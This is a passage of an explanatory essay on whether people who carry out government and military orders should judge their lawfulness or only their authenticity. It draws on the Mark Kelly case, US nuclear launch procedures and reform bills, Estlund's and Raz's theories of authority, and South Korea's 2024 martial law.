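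President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* quotes Eric Carpenter, of Florida International University, who dismissed the charge because the six were only telling troops to follow the law. The FBI sought to question the lawmakers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Defense Department threatened to recall Kelly to active duty for a court-martial. It could threaten only Kelly because he was a retired Navy captain, and military retirees remain subject to court-martial, as the free-speech organisation FIRE explains. In February 2026 federal prosecutors asked a grand jury to indict the lawmakers, but it declined.

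Hegseth had already censured Kelly in January and ordered a review of his retired rank, which could also have cut his pension. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Hegseth found that Kelly had "characterized lawful military operations as illegal" and had counselled troops to refuse orders connected with them. Kelly sued on 12 January. On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the punishment while the case continued.

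Forty-one former military leaders and the Vet Voice Foundation had supported Kelly in a brief. They called his remarks a "restatement of a settled principle of military law", according to *Kelly v. Hegseth*, published by States United, which helped represent them. The Justice Department gave notice of an appeal later that month (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment*, 2026). When a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 7 May, most of its judges seemed ready to reject the government's arguments (Cole, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*, 2026). Judge Nina Pillard remarked that the naval academy at Annapolis teaches every cadet the duty to refuse illegal orders.

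The two sides agree that troops may refuse unlawful orders but disagree about what Kelly was telling them to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* explains that the government reads the video together with his later criticism of military decisions and infers that he was counselling disobedience to lawful orders. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* replies that nobody can incite disobedience to orders that no one has given. That reply is slightly too simple, because the censure concerned operations that were already under way, such as the boat strikes. Pillard gave a better answer, reported in Reason (2026), by observing that Hegseth's letter did not identify any specific orders that Kelly had supposedly told troops to disobey.

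Leon's ruling protects a retired officer's freedom to speak about the duty. It does not decide whether any particular order was lawful, and it would not protect a serving soldier who watched the video and refused an order that turned out to be lawful. News From The States' *One year later, former national defense Dems stand by illegal orders video* (2026) reported that a group of the lawmakers stood by the video's message on 19 November 2026.

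### What service members understand

Most US troops seem to know that the duty exists. In June 2025, before the video, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members about it. They reported in The Conversation that only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% did not know and 2% had no comment, so about four in five recognised some limit.

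The researchers also asked the troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. The most common concrete example, given by 26%, was harming civilians. These answers fit the manifest-illegality test well, but we learn little from them about orders whose illegality is harder to see. Carpenter and Santoso's own definition, which HuffPost's *Prominent Democratic Veterans Urge Troops To Defy 'Illegal Orders'* quotes, covers orders that "clearly violate" the Constitution, human rights standards or the Geneva Conventions, so it also leaves out orders that violate the Constitution less clearly.

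Another question in the survey shows that troops' answers about a specific order can differ greatly from their answers about unlawful orders in general. Asked whether they would follow an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% of the troops who received the question said yes. Among those whom the researchers first asked to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, the figure fell to 56%. Even after this reminder, more than half said they would obey, although troops most often named harming civilians as an example of an unlawful order. Nobody knows how well these survey answers predict what the same people would do if given a real order.

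An older Army survey suggests that service members also have trouble applying their training in the field. In 2006 a mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Twenty-eight percent of the soldiers and 31% of the marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. The question covered more than orders, so the results don't show how often an order was the cause.

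### Civilian officials

Articles 90 and 92 do not apply to ordinary civil servants. An American official who refuses an instruction usually risks discipline or dismissal, not prison. Federal law forbids agencies to punish most employees for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, and in 2017 Congress extended that protection to orders that would require them to break a rule or regulation. The violation need not be obvious, but the employee has to be right that the order would require one. A civilian who obeys an unlawful order has less legal protection than a soldier, because the defense in Rule 916(d) applies only in courts-martial.

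German civil servants have a procedure much like the one in the Italian armed forces. An official who doubts that an instruction is lawful must raise the doubt with the immediate superior and then, if the superior insists, with the next one up. If the second superior confirms the instruction, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it. The exceptions are instructions that violate human dignity or that the official can recognise as requiring an offence.

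## Where in the nuclear chain is lawfulness judged?

In the US nuclear chain of command, lawyers and senior officers are responsible for judging whether an order is lawful before it reaches the crews, who check only that it is authentic. The German civil service also refers questions of lawfulness to superiors, but only after a subordinate raises a doubt.

Much of what the public knows about this comes from a hearing on 14 November 2017. It was the first on the subject in 41 years by the foreign affairs committee of either house of Congress. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and Senator Chris Murphy said that he and others feared an unstable president might order a strike. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) records testimony from General Robert Kehler, who ran Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013; Peter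 Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University; and Brian McKeon, a lawyer and former acting under secretary of defense for policy.

In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017) wrote that crews must have "complete confidence" that others have applied the highest legal standards, from choosing the targets to the president's command. When he served in a launch control centre, he relied on the people above him to know whether his targets were legal. When he became the commander, he considered it his responsibility to answer that question. McKeon said the system protects a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to decide and leaves the burden to four-star generals and the defense secretary.

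### What the lawyers review

Most of the legal work happens long before a crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then choose targets and match weapons to them. According to Knight-Boyle, lawyers take part throughout to keep each option within the law of armed conflict. The finished options go into the book kept near the president.

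The lawyers apply the same principles to nuclear weapons as to any other weapon. A strike must serve a military purpose (necessity), it must be aimed at military targets, not civilians (distinction), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). Proportionality can permit a very large number of civilian deaths. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that an option that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million Americans, though someone would have to show the lawyer that it would have that effect.

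If no prepared option suits a crisis, Strategic Command can build a new one. Lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff still review it before it goes to the president, but they work faster than usual. An option using a few weapons can be ready fairly quickly, but one using hundreds for entirely new objectives takes longer, partly because of the legal review.

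After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing whether there would be any legal review if a president simply picked an option from the book. Kehler replied that every option had already undergone one. He added that more legal discussion "would be appropriate" if the situation was completely different from those the planners had considered, but he did not say that it was required.

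This gap is serious because the same strike can be lawful on one occasion and unlawful on another. Destroying an enemy's missile silos may be proportionate when the missiles are about to hit American cities, but it is much harder to justify when the enemy has only made threats. The page in the book, the targets and the expected deaths are the same in both cases. A lawyer who approved the option years earlier did so for the circumstances the planners described.

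### Who wakes whom

Feaver told the senators to separate two situations. In one the military wakes the president, and in the other the president wakes the military.

The military wakes the president when its sensors detect an attack. Kehler said a land-based missile from Eurasia would take about 30 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a submarine's missile under 15. Knight-Boyle cites experts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Officers would work from what Kehler called a "playbook" that lawyers had already vetted. McKeon had no doubt that the Constitution lets a president respond to a nuclear attack without asking Congress. So the president's power to give the order and the legality of the strike itself, the two parts of lawfulness, are largely settled in advance, and the urgent question is whether the attack is real.

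When the president wakes the military, there is no such deadline. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his own operations centre to ask, "What's going on here?" He would then have wanted to know whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake, the conditions US policy sets for using nuclear weapons. If those conditions were not met, he would have told the president he needed more information. Feaver expected many advisers and lawyers to join the conversation, so the president would not be persuading one officer over the telephone.

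Three months earlier, Feaver had told PBS News Hour that the president needs nobody's agreement, but that in practice the chain of command would have plenty of opportunity to walk back a rash decision.

Lawfulness is also harder to judge in this second situation, because someone has to ask whether the president may start the war at all. McKeon thought that a first strike on North Korea would need authorization from Congress unless an attack was imminent, and that North Korea merely having a missile able to reach the United States did not make an attack imminent. Feaver, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, suggested that lawyers should look at whether the United Nations resolutions from the Korean War, which ended in an armistice and not a peace treaty, might already supply some authority.

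Kehler said an order had to pass two tests: it had to come from someone with command authority and comply with the law of armed conflict. He left the extent of the president's constitutional power for Congress to "hammer out". An officer who applied only those two tests could accept an order for a strike that complied with the law of armed conflict but began a war the president had no power to begin. When Murphy pressed him, Kehler agreed that legal authority was part of the decision.

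The legal check may be weakest when a war is already under way. Weaver was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who behaved erratically during a war. A call about nuclear weapons would surprise nobody then. The president's powers are also widest in wartime, and it is easier to argue that a nuclear strike is proportionate.

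### Would anyone refuse?

Kehler said he would have told a president who skipped the usual process, "I have a question about this," and, "I am not ready to proceed." When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

McKeon thought the president would probably tell the defense secretary to order the commander to proceed. If the commander still refused, the president would need a new secretary or a new commander, and the country would have a constitutional crisis. Senator Todd Young asked what standard the commander should apply, such as whether no reasonable person could think the strike proportionate, but neither McKeon nor Kehler could name one.

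Feaver told the committee that nuclear orders are also presumed lawful, but that they are so extraordinary that lawyers would examine them anyway. Lawyers probably would if there were time, but the presumption would still apply. If a calm president chose a vetted option and the lawyers disagreed about whether the occasion justified it, the order would hardly be manifestly illegal, and the general would have the same legal reasons to obey as a private.

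Knight-Boyle points out that the officers who must accept or reject the legal case are not lawyers. Kehler always had a legal adviser beside him, and said such advisers were not shy about speaking up. By statute, unless the president directs otherwise, the chain runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to the head of Strategic Command. But the president's call would probably go first to the command centre in the Pentagon, whose staff could turn the order into a launch message in about a minute. The legal check would then depend first on the duty officer there, who would have to stop and call other people in. Kehler could not imagine officers in that position answering, "You got it, boss," though he conceded it was theoretically possible.

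Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, was far more doubtful. He argued that the system exists to enable the president, not to restrain him. When a reader suggested that Strategic Command would recognise an unprovoked launch as unlawful, he called the idea wishful thinking, because its drills are for carrying out orders quickly, not questioning them. Kehler's testimony at the hearing a year later is good evidence that at least one commander believed he had a duty to refuse, but weaker evidence of what his successors would do. When Booker asked for cases in the past 50 years of American officers refusing orders they considered unlawful, Kehler said he knew of no case in which anyone had intentionally issued such an order, but of many in which lawyers had raised and resolved problems before an order went out.

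The senators wanted different reassurances. Ed Markey refused to rely on generals to resist a president who had chosen most of them. Jim Risch wanted North Korea to understand that no "army of lawyers" would hold up a decision in the heat of battle. If Risch was right, the legal check is weakest when the president must decide quickly.

### Schlesinger and Milley

At least twice, senior officials are said to have improvised their own check. Knight-Boyle dates Schlesinger's reported instruction about Nixon to 1974, and says officers could also seek approval for a nuclear launch order from Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Wellerstein considered the story unsubstantiated and said such a veto would have been unconstitutional. A reader replied by quoting Schlesinger's New York Times obituary, which said he had confirmed the story years later. His confirmation is decent evidence that he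 gave the instruction, but it doesn't show how far down the chain the instruction went or whether anyone would have followed it.

The second case is better documented. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was worried about President Trump's behaviour after the 2020 election, particularly after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from the president. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. In September 2021 he defended his actions before the House Armed Services Committee.

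Milley had a legal difficulty because the chairman advises the president but commands nobody. McKeon had told the Senate in 2017 that the chairman was not in the chain of command, as the statute he cited provides. Knight-Boyle writes that subordinates would have had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions, and that either man, once alerted, might have had little power to stop a launch. An officer who delayed an authentic order while telephoning Milley could not have cited a rule requiring the call.

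Milley's check, like Schlesinger's, concerned the president's fitness. As far as these accounts show, neither man asked anyone to judge whether an order was lawful.

### Putting the checks into law

Five days after the Senate hearing, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman proposed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) that named officials judge lawfulness. They objected to any safeguard that depends on military disobedience "without clear legal backing". They worried about a president who starts a nuclear war without proper advice, but also about officers who refuse a proper order because they doubt it, and about an intruder who injects a false one.

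Under Betts and Waxman's plan, a first strike would need two certificates in addition to the usual codes. The defense secretary or a designee would certify only that the order is valid, meaning that it definitely comes from the president. The attorney general or a designee would certify that it is legal. Betts and Waxman would prefer that the executive branch adopt this rule itself, but they think Congress could impose it.

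In May 2025 U.S. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, introduced *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. The bill would make the defense secretary, who need not be a lawyer, responsible for judging both whether the president gave the order and whether it is legal. It would forbid spending money on a first strike unless the secretary had certified to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal", but it defines neither word. A secretary who was sure that the president had given the order but unsure that it was legal could not certify only the first.

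The bill has one advantage over the review of prepared options. The secretary must certify the president's actual decision no more than seven days before the strike, so an old approval of the plan would not be enough.

Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would instead require Congress to approve a first strike. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* describes an earlier version of their bill, which required a declaration of war that expressly authorized nuclear weapons, unless the president had determined that an enemy had already launched a nuclear attack. The bill would make part of the legal question easier to answer without requiring anyone new to certify anything, because whether Congress has voted is public. Even a launch crew might know that from the news, though it could not tell whether an enemy had just attacked.

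| Proposal | Who confirms that the order is authentic? | Who confirms that it is lawful? | When does the requirement not apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary or designee, besides the usual codes | Attorney general or designee | Under enemy attack |
| Peters's bill | Defense secretary, besides the usual codes | Defense secretary | In a declared war, after a nuclear attack, or when a missile is on its way |
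| Markey and Lieu's bill (earlier version) | Nobody new | Nobody new, but Congress must authorize the strike | After an enemy nuclear launch |

### Objections and replies

Critics worry first about delay. Betts and Waxman answer that their certificates would not be needed during an enemy attack, and Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn’t come down to just one person*, adds that a defense secretary would almost certainly be reachable. Both replies are convincing when no missiles are in the air. They are less convincing when officials disagree about whether an attack has begun because, as Knight-Boyle warns, those officials could lose time arguing over which procedure applies.

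That argument could easily arise. Betts and Waxman don't define "conditions of enemy attack". Peters's bill has definitions, but they produce odd results. Its missile exception covers any missile heading for the territory of the United States, a NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia, whether or not it carries a nuclear warhead. One conventional missile aimed at an airfield in Poland would therefore let the president order a nuclear strike without a certificate. Yet a nuclear explosion that sank an American aircraft carrier in mid-ocean would not seem to count as a nuclear attack, because the bill counts only detonations on territory. Peters grants that critics have a valid point when they say the missile exception weakens the bill too much.

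Deterrence is a harder objection. Kehler told the Senate that nobody can foresee every scenario and that limits written in advance might weaken the deterrent and the crews' trust in their orders. Senator Marco Rubio suggested that uncertainty about an American nuclear response may have discouraged Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons in 1991, and all three witnesses agreed that this ambiguity was still useful. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, pointed out that the existing system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

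Betts and Waxman respond that their proposal would keep the option of striking first and make it more dependable, because an officer who has the attorney general's certificate has less reason to hesitate. This answer works well for plainly lawful orders. But if the attorney general can refuse to certify an order, some threats of a first strike become less believable. Peters admits this trade-off, and it is hard to see how any effective check could avoid it.

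The remaining objection is Knight-Boyle's, who finds it constitutionally and democratically problematic to give unelected officials what would amount to a veto over an elected president. When senators asked McKeon about adding another official, he answered that "hard cases make bad law". Betts and Waxman expected the constitutional objection and defend the certificates as a way to ensure that the president's commands are properly carried out. They add that if the attorney general judged each order, Congress would not have to settle in advance when a president may act alone.

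The objection also fails to account for Kehler, who believed he could refuse an illegal order even though nobody had elected him either. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes keeping launch authority out of military hands as a virtue of the present protocol. On that view, a civilian attorney general is a better person to hold a veto than a general. Almost all nuclear states claim to have some version of a two-person rule, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and many give an important role to a defence minister or the head of the general staff.

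A bigger weakness is that the president can dismiss the certifiers. McKeon's remedy for a stubborn commander, dismissal, would also work on a stubborn attorney general, though firing one to get a nuclear strike certified would alarm everyone further down the chain. Markey and Lieu's bill avoids this problem because a president cannot dismiss Congress. Bruce Blair described a different gap in the bill in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, which is that a war Congress had authorized might go on for years before a president made a terrible decision to use nuclear weapons in it.

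None of these proposals is law. After the 2017 hearing, the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, said he did "not see a legislative solution today", and the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that Markey and Lieu lacked the bipartisan support they needed. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* lists Peters's bill as still in committee, and in April 2026 Peters was still urging Congress to pass it. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

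## Should people who carry out orders judge whether they are lawful?

Betts, Waxman and Peters would leave the legal judgement to officials near the top and let the crews check only the codes. Many people would extend that arrangement to ordinary government. They think whoever carries out an order should confirm that it is authentic and then obey it, unless anyone could see that it is criminal.

### The case for checking only authenticity

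The person at the end of a chain of command usually knows less than the person at the top. An article in Lacuna makes this point about soldiers, who have little time and little relevant information, and so seem to have reason to defer to better-informed institutions. Someone who has to guess whether a building holds enemy fighters, or whether a judge has signed a warrant, will block lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. The commander can't always supply the missing facts, because some are secret and a plan is more likely to leak if everyone involved has to understand it.

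Subordinates may judge badly even when they have the facts. Noam Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, draws on psychological research to argue that people need law partly because common biases distort their judgement when they decide case by case. One is the self-serving bias, which may lead an officer who dreads a mission to overestimate the strength of the legal doubts about it.

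The deterrence argument, familiar from Hering's case, fits a simple model. An enemy would gain *G* by attacking and lose *L* if the victim retaliated. If the enemy thinks retaliation has probability *p*, it holds back if *pL* is greater than *G*. Legal scruples among the people who carry out orders lower *p*, and so does delay, because a missile still in its silo when the enemy's warhead lands cannot be used to retaliate.

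Letting officers judge whether orders are lawful could also weaken elected control of the military, since voters choose the president but not the colonels. Feaver, the political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, has long held that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. If officers could refuse any order they thought unlawful, some would present their policy objections as legal ones, and a government's power to act would depend on which officer received the order. Even infrequent refusals could cause trouble. If an operation needs ten commanders, and each would mistakenly refuse one lawful order in twenty, independently of the others, at least one would refuse in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of lawful operations.

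Responsibility also gets harder to trace as more people share the judgement. When a president decides alone, voters and courts know whom to blame. If a general, two lawyers and ten commanders all agreed that the order was lawful, each can blame the others, and the president can say that the lawyers approved it.

### Estlund's jailer

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, David Estlund (2007) states the case for deference more exactly. He asks whether soldiers should obey ordinary orders in a war they believe is unjust. He sets the law aside and considers only morality, but his question is also about whether a subordinate may leave the judgement to somebody else.

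Estlund imagines a jailer who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their honest best. The jailer could let the prisoner escape without anyone suspecting him, but Estlund thinks he should lock the man up. For readers who reject that conclusion, Estlund offers a milder case. The prisoner did embezzle $1,000, but the court sentenced him to 20 years, when anything above five is indefensible. If the jailer should not secretly release him after five years, people can sometimes have a duty to carry out a decision they know is wrong.

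The duty comes from the trial, however, not from the order alone. Estlund imagines replacing the trial with a vote on whom citizens would like to see in jail. Everyone, including the defendant, has one vote, so the procedure is fair in a way, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty. The jailer can no longer say that other people have looked after that question. Under Estlund's honest mistake standard, a mistaken order can bind a subordinate only if it came from a legitimate process in which people made an honest and competent effort to get the answer right. In war, soldiers should defer when the institutions above them are "duly looking after the question" of whether the war is just.

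Even a good process cannot make every order binding. An order loses its authority if it is "not even close" to what would be just given the facts as the authority describes them, or if that description is not close to a reasonable reading of the evidence. A court can bind the jailer to a sentence that is too long, but not to torture. Estlund calls this room for mistakes the authority's range of error. He thinks a commander who wrongly cuts prisoners from three meals a day to two, to save food, might still be within it. He points out that American military law allows no such margin, since even a slightly unlawful order has no legal force.

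Other philosophers dispute how far the duty goes. In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018), Massimo Renzo argues that soldiers of a legitimate state acting in good faith have an obligation to obey that other reasons may override. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) contends that neither Renzo nor Estlund has shown that soldiers must obey at all. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund defends only the modest claim that the view is "neither obvious nor absurd". He discusses only cases in which the authority has done all that anyone could expect to avoid an unjust war and has considered every significant argument and piece of evidence available to the soldier. He also allows that authority may lapse when the mistake is obvious. He suggests that this might be because a subordinate may disobey only for reasons that the decision-makers probably did not consider and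 that would have left them no excuse for their decision.

### Raz on great mistakes and clear ones

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another person's. He answers that an authority is legitimate when people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by working out each case themselves. He calls this the service conception. Quigley (2023) notes in *Against Deference to Authority* that Raz's account justifies authority piecemeal. A superior might therefore have legitimate authority on some matters but not others.

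A legitimate authority's directive replaces some of a subordinate's other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Raz calls this pre-emption. In his example, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier strong reasons not to. The soldier admits that the friend may be right but says that it is not for him to decide.

If the soldier had to weigh all the reasons before obeying, he would gain nothing from having an authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz therefore distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones, using the example of a long sum. If only one number in the column has a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. Another total may be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without adding up the column again. A subordinate can catch clear mistakes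 without redoing the authority's work, but to catch all the great ones he would have to redo it every time. Raz takes no position on whether clearly mistaken directives are binding, and argues only that an exception for them would not defeat the purpose of having an authority. The exception for manifestly unlawful orders in military law works in much the same way, although it also requires the wrong to be serious.

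Gur doubts that the exception is compatible with pre-emption. Even competent authorities occasionally order things so gravely and manifestly wrong that subordinates must disobey. Nobody can list those cases in advance, so a subordinate has to recognize them by weighing the reasons for and against obeying, which pre-emption was supposed to make unnecessary. *Second-Order Reasons* (1989) makes the related point that people in institutions often rely on rules about which reasons to consider, but need some familiarity with the underlying values to apply those rules.

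Gur's objection may not refute Raz, who could reply that noticing an obvious wrong takes far less work than fully weighing the reasons for and against the order. But noticing one still requires some knowledge of what the order is for. For example, a missile officer who sees only a plan number cannot catch even a clear mistake about the target.

### The case for judging lawfulness

An authenticity check doesn't stop the rightful holder of a power from abusing it, as the agency director's command against the protest organisers showed. Someone other than the director has to ask whether there are warrants.

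In the past, leaders could seldom do much harm without help. In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands that his subjects lend him. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. Both writers described a limit on power that does not depend on written law. Leaders need soldiers, clerks and police officers to carry out an abuse, and some of them might refuse.

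The arithmetic that makes refusal a worry for elected control can also make it a strong limit on unlawful orders. If an unlawful operation needs ten commanders and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing, all ten will cooperate only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. The protection shrinks quickly if the leader can replace those who refuse, or needs only two crews out of five, as in a Minuteman squadron. A leader who can give the work to machines needs even fewer willing people.

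But cooperation is a crude safeguard. People also withhold it from lawful orders, and they may obey unlawful ones out of loyalty or fear. La Boétie was trying to explain why so many people obey tyrants.

### South Korea's martial law

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, and soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, which was controlled by opponents he called "anti-state" forces. The orders to the troops were authentic, since they came from the president and his defence minister through the normal chain of command. But the decree was unlawful. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had no legal grounds for it and had not followed the required procedures, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026).

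South Korea's constitution gives a president special powers over the executive and the courts under martial law, but none over the legislature. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all lawmakers demand it, which meant 151 of 300. The outcome therefore depended heavily on whether the troops let enough lawmakers vote.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, said three days later that the defence minister had told him to drag the lawmakers out. He said he had considered the order plainly illegal and had not carried it out, though he knew he might be guilty of insubordination. He later testified that Yoon had telephoned him with a similar order. Yoon denied it, and the minister claimed he had meant soldiers, not lawmakers. Kwak had obeyed other orders, and his men had flown to the Assembly and broken in through the windows. Prosecutors charged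 him for his part in the operation.

Other officers stalled. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he did not know why they needed to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the same command, testified that his superior told him to send men in to bring the lawmakers out. Cho answered that his unit could not do this alone, and he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he stopped writing down names as the military's counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, read him a list of people to track down.

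Kwak said his reason was that the order was illegal, but Kim Moon-sang was asking a routine question about a flight and Cho raised a practical difficulty. Asking a superior to explain an order is much less risky for a subordinate than telling him it is a crime. Delay was nearly as useful as refusal that night, because 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law within about two and a half hours of Yoon's announcement.

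If the troops had kept out 40 of the lawmakers who voted to end martial law, the vote would have fallen one short. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026) attributes the collapse of martial law to the lawmakers, who broke through the cordon and gathered enough votes. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Its explanation is probably better. Soldiers refusing orders could not have ended martial law without a vote, but the special forces already inside the building could probably have prevented the vote if they had been willing to use enough force. This isn't certain, because parliamentary staff had barricaded the doors and a crowd had gathered outside.

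In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. His appeal is pending, and EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty. A smaller case against him became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence (eight, according to KSL) for violating Cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and using his security service to resist arrest.

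That last offence shows that people in the chain also cooperate with unlawful orders. In early January 2025 Yoon's guards blocked investigators who had come with a court warrant to arrest him. Less than two weeks later most of the guards stood aside and the investigators arrested him.

In another case, the order would have been much harder to recognize as unlawful. Prosecutors accused Yoon of covertly sending drones to Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and give himself a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. The court also sentenced the former defence minister to 23 years and Yeo to 10. Whoever flew the drones could have had an authentic order for a secret military mission that gave no hint of its purpose.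 An operator who doubted the order and asked superiors about it might have been asking people who were part of the plan.

### How well the arguments hold up

Estlund's argument for deference holds only if someone higher up has actually examined the question. South Korea's constitution gave part of that job to the Cabinet. But several of the 11 members whom Yoon called to his office testified that he only told them what he had decided, and he called nine others too late or not at all. A sergeant on one of the helicopters had no way of knowing this, and if he assumed that the proper people had considered the decree, he was mistaken.

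He could still judge what he was told to do. Even if he accepted Yoon's claim that the Assembly was full of "anti-state" forces, dragging elected lawmakers out to stop a vote was far from anything the constitution allowed. That order would have failed Estlund's range-of-error test, though an order to guard the gates might have passed.

Estlund expects soldiers to judge for themselves whether his conditions are met, and he lists warning signs such as official deception and severe limits on public debate. Lefkowitz (2010), in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice*, likewise argues that Estlund's theory allows individuals to assess the justice of the wars they fight. So Estlund does not really support checking only whether an order is authentic. A code can help show which office sent an order, but his condition concerns how that office reached its decision.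 The lawyers' review of prepared nuclear options comes closer to meeting that condition, at least for the circumstances the lawyers had in mind.

Whether subordinates know enough to judge an order depends on which facts matter. People on the spot may know more than their commander about who is in a building, but less about why the commander wants it cleared. Yoon's officers could not observe the Cabinet meeting, but they knew they were dealing with legislators trying to vote.

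The deterrence argument holds only for acts that must be fast or threats that must be believable, and even there it is weaker than it seems. If retaliation would destroy an enemy's cities, reducing its probability from 100% to 80% will tempt the enemy only if attacking is worth more than 80% of that loss. Officers who refuse only unlawful orders also have no reason to refuse a lawful retaliation. Their refusals mainly weaken threats of unlawful acts, which a government may still find useful but can hardly defend as a lawful power. Lost time is a more serious problem when missiles are minutes away, but most government orders are not that urgent. In Seoul, the urgency came from Yoon's need to act before the Assembly could vote.

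Elected control gives officers no reason to help a president exceed the powers of his office. The Assembly was elected too, and the officers who stalled helped it check the president. Inconsistent refusals are still a concern when an order's legality is open to honest dispute. In November 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Han Duck-soo, who had been Yoon's prime minister, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help impose martial law. The judges split 9–3 even after two lower courts had examined the evidence, and an officer who has to judge a superior's intentions at midnight can't be expected to do better.

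Keeping responsibility with one person works only while somebody can still hold that person to account. The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after the decree, but it might not have had the chance if the troops had cleared the chamber.

A person who carries out orders can defensibly check only that an order is authentic if someone independent of whoever gave it, knowing the relevant facts, has already judged that particular order lawful, and there is evidence of that judgement. The fraud suspect's account is an easy case because a judge has ordered the freeze. The agency's staff can confirm that the court order is genuine and covers the account, without retrying the case. When there is no time for a fresh judgement, an earlier review can replace it, but only if the circumstances are close to those the reviewers considered. The person should still see enough of the order to notice an obvious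 crime.

It is defensible to ask someone to judge whether an order is lawful if they can read the whole order, obtain the facts it depends on and get legal advice before they have to act. They also need protection from dismissal by whoever gave the order, and somewhere to refer disputed cases so that the answer does not depend on which officer received the order. A drone operator with a set of coordinates and a secret mission has none of this, so his certification would be weak evidence that the order is lawful.

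## How do other public offices divide the two checks?

The US Treasury pays most of the federal government's bills without deciding whether each payment is legal. An official at the agency requesting the payment has already certified that it is, and may have to repay the money personally if the payment was illegal. British spending, presidential orders and the invasion of Iraq show other ways to make someone answerable for lawfulness.

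### Who vouches for a federal payment

At most agencies, one employee enters a payment in the Treasury's Secure Payment System and another, the certifying official, examines and approves it. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service then sends the money. The bureau made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

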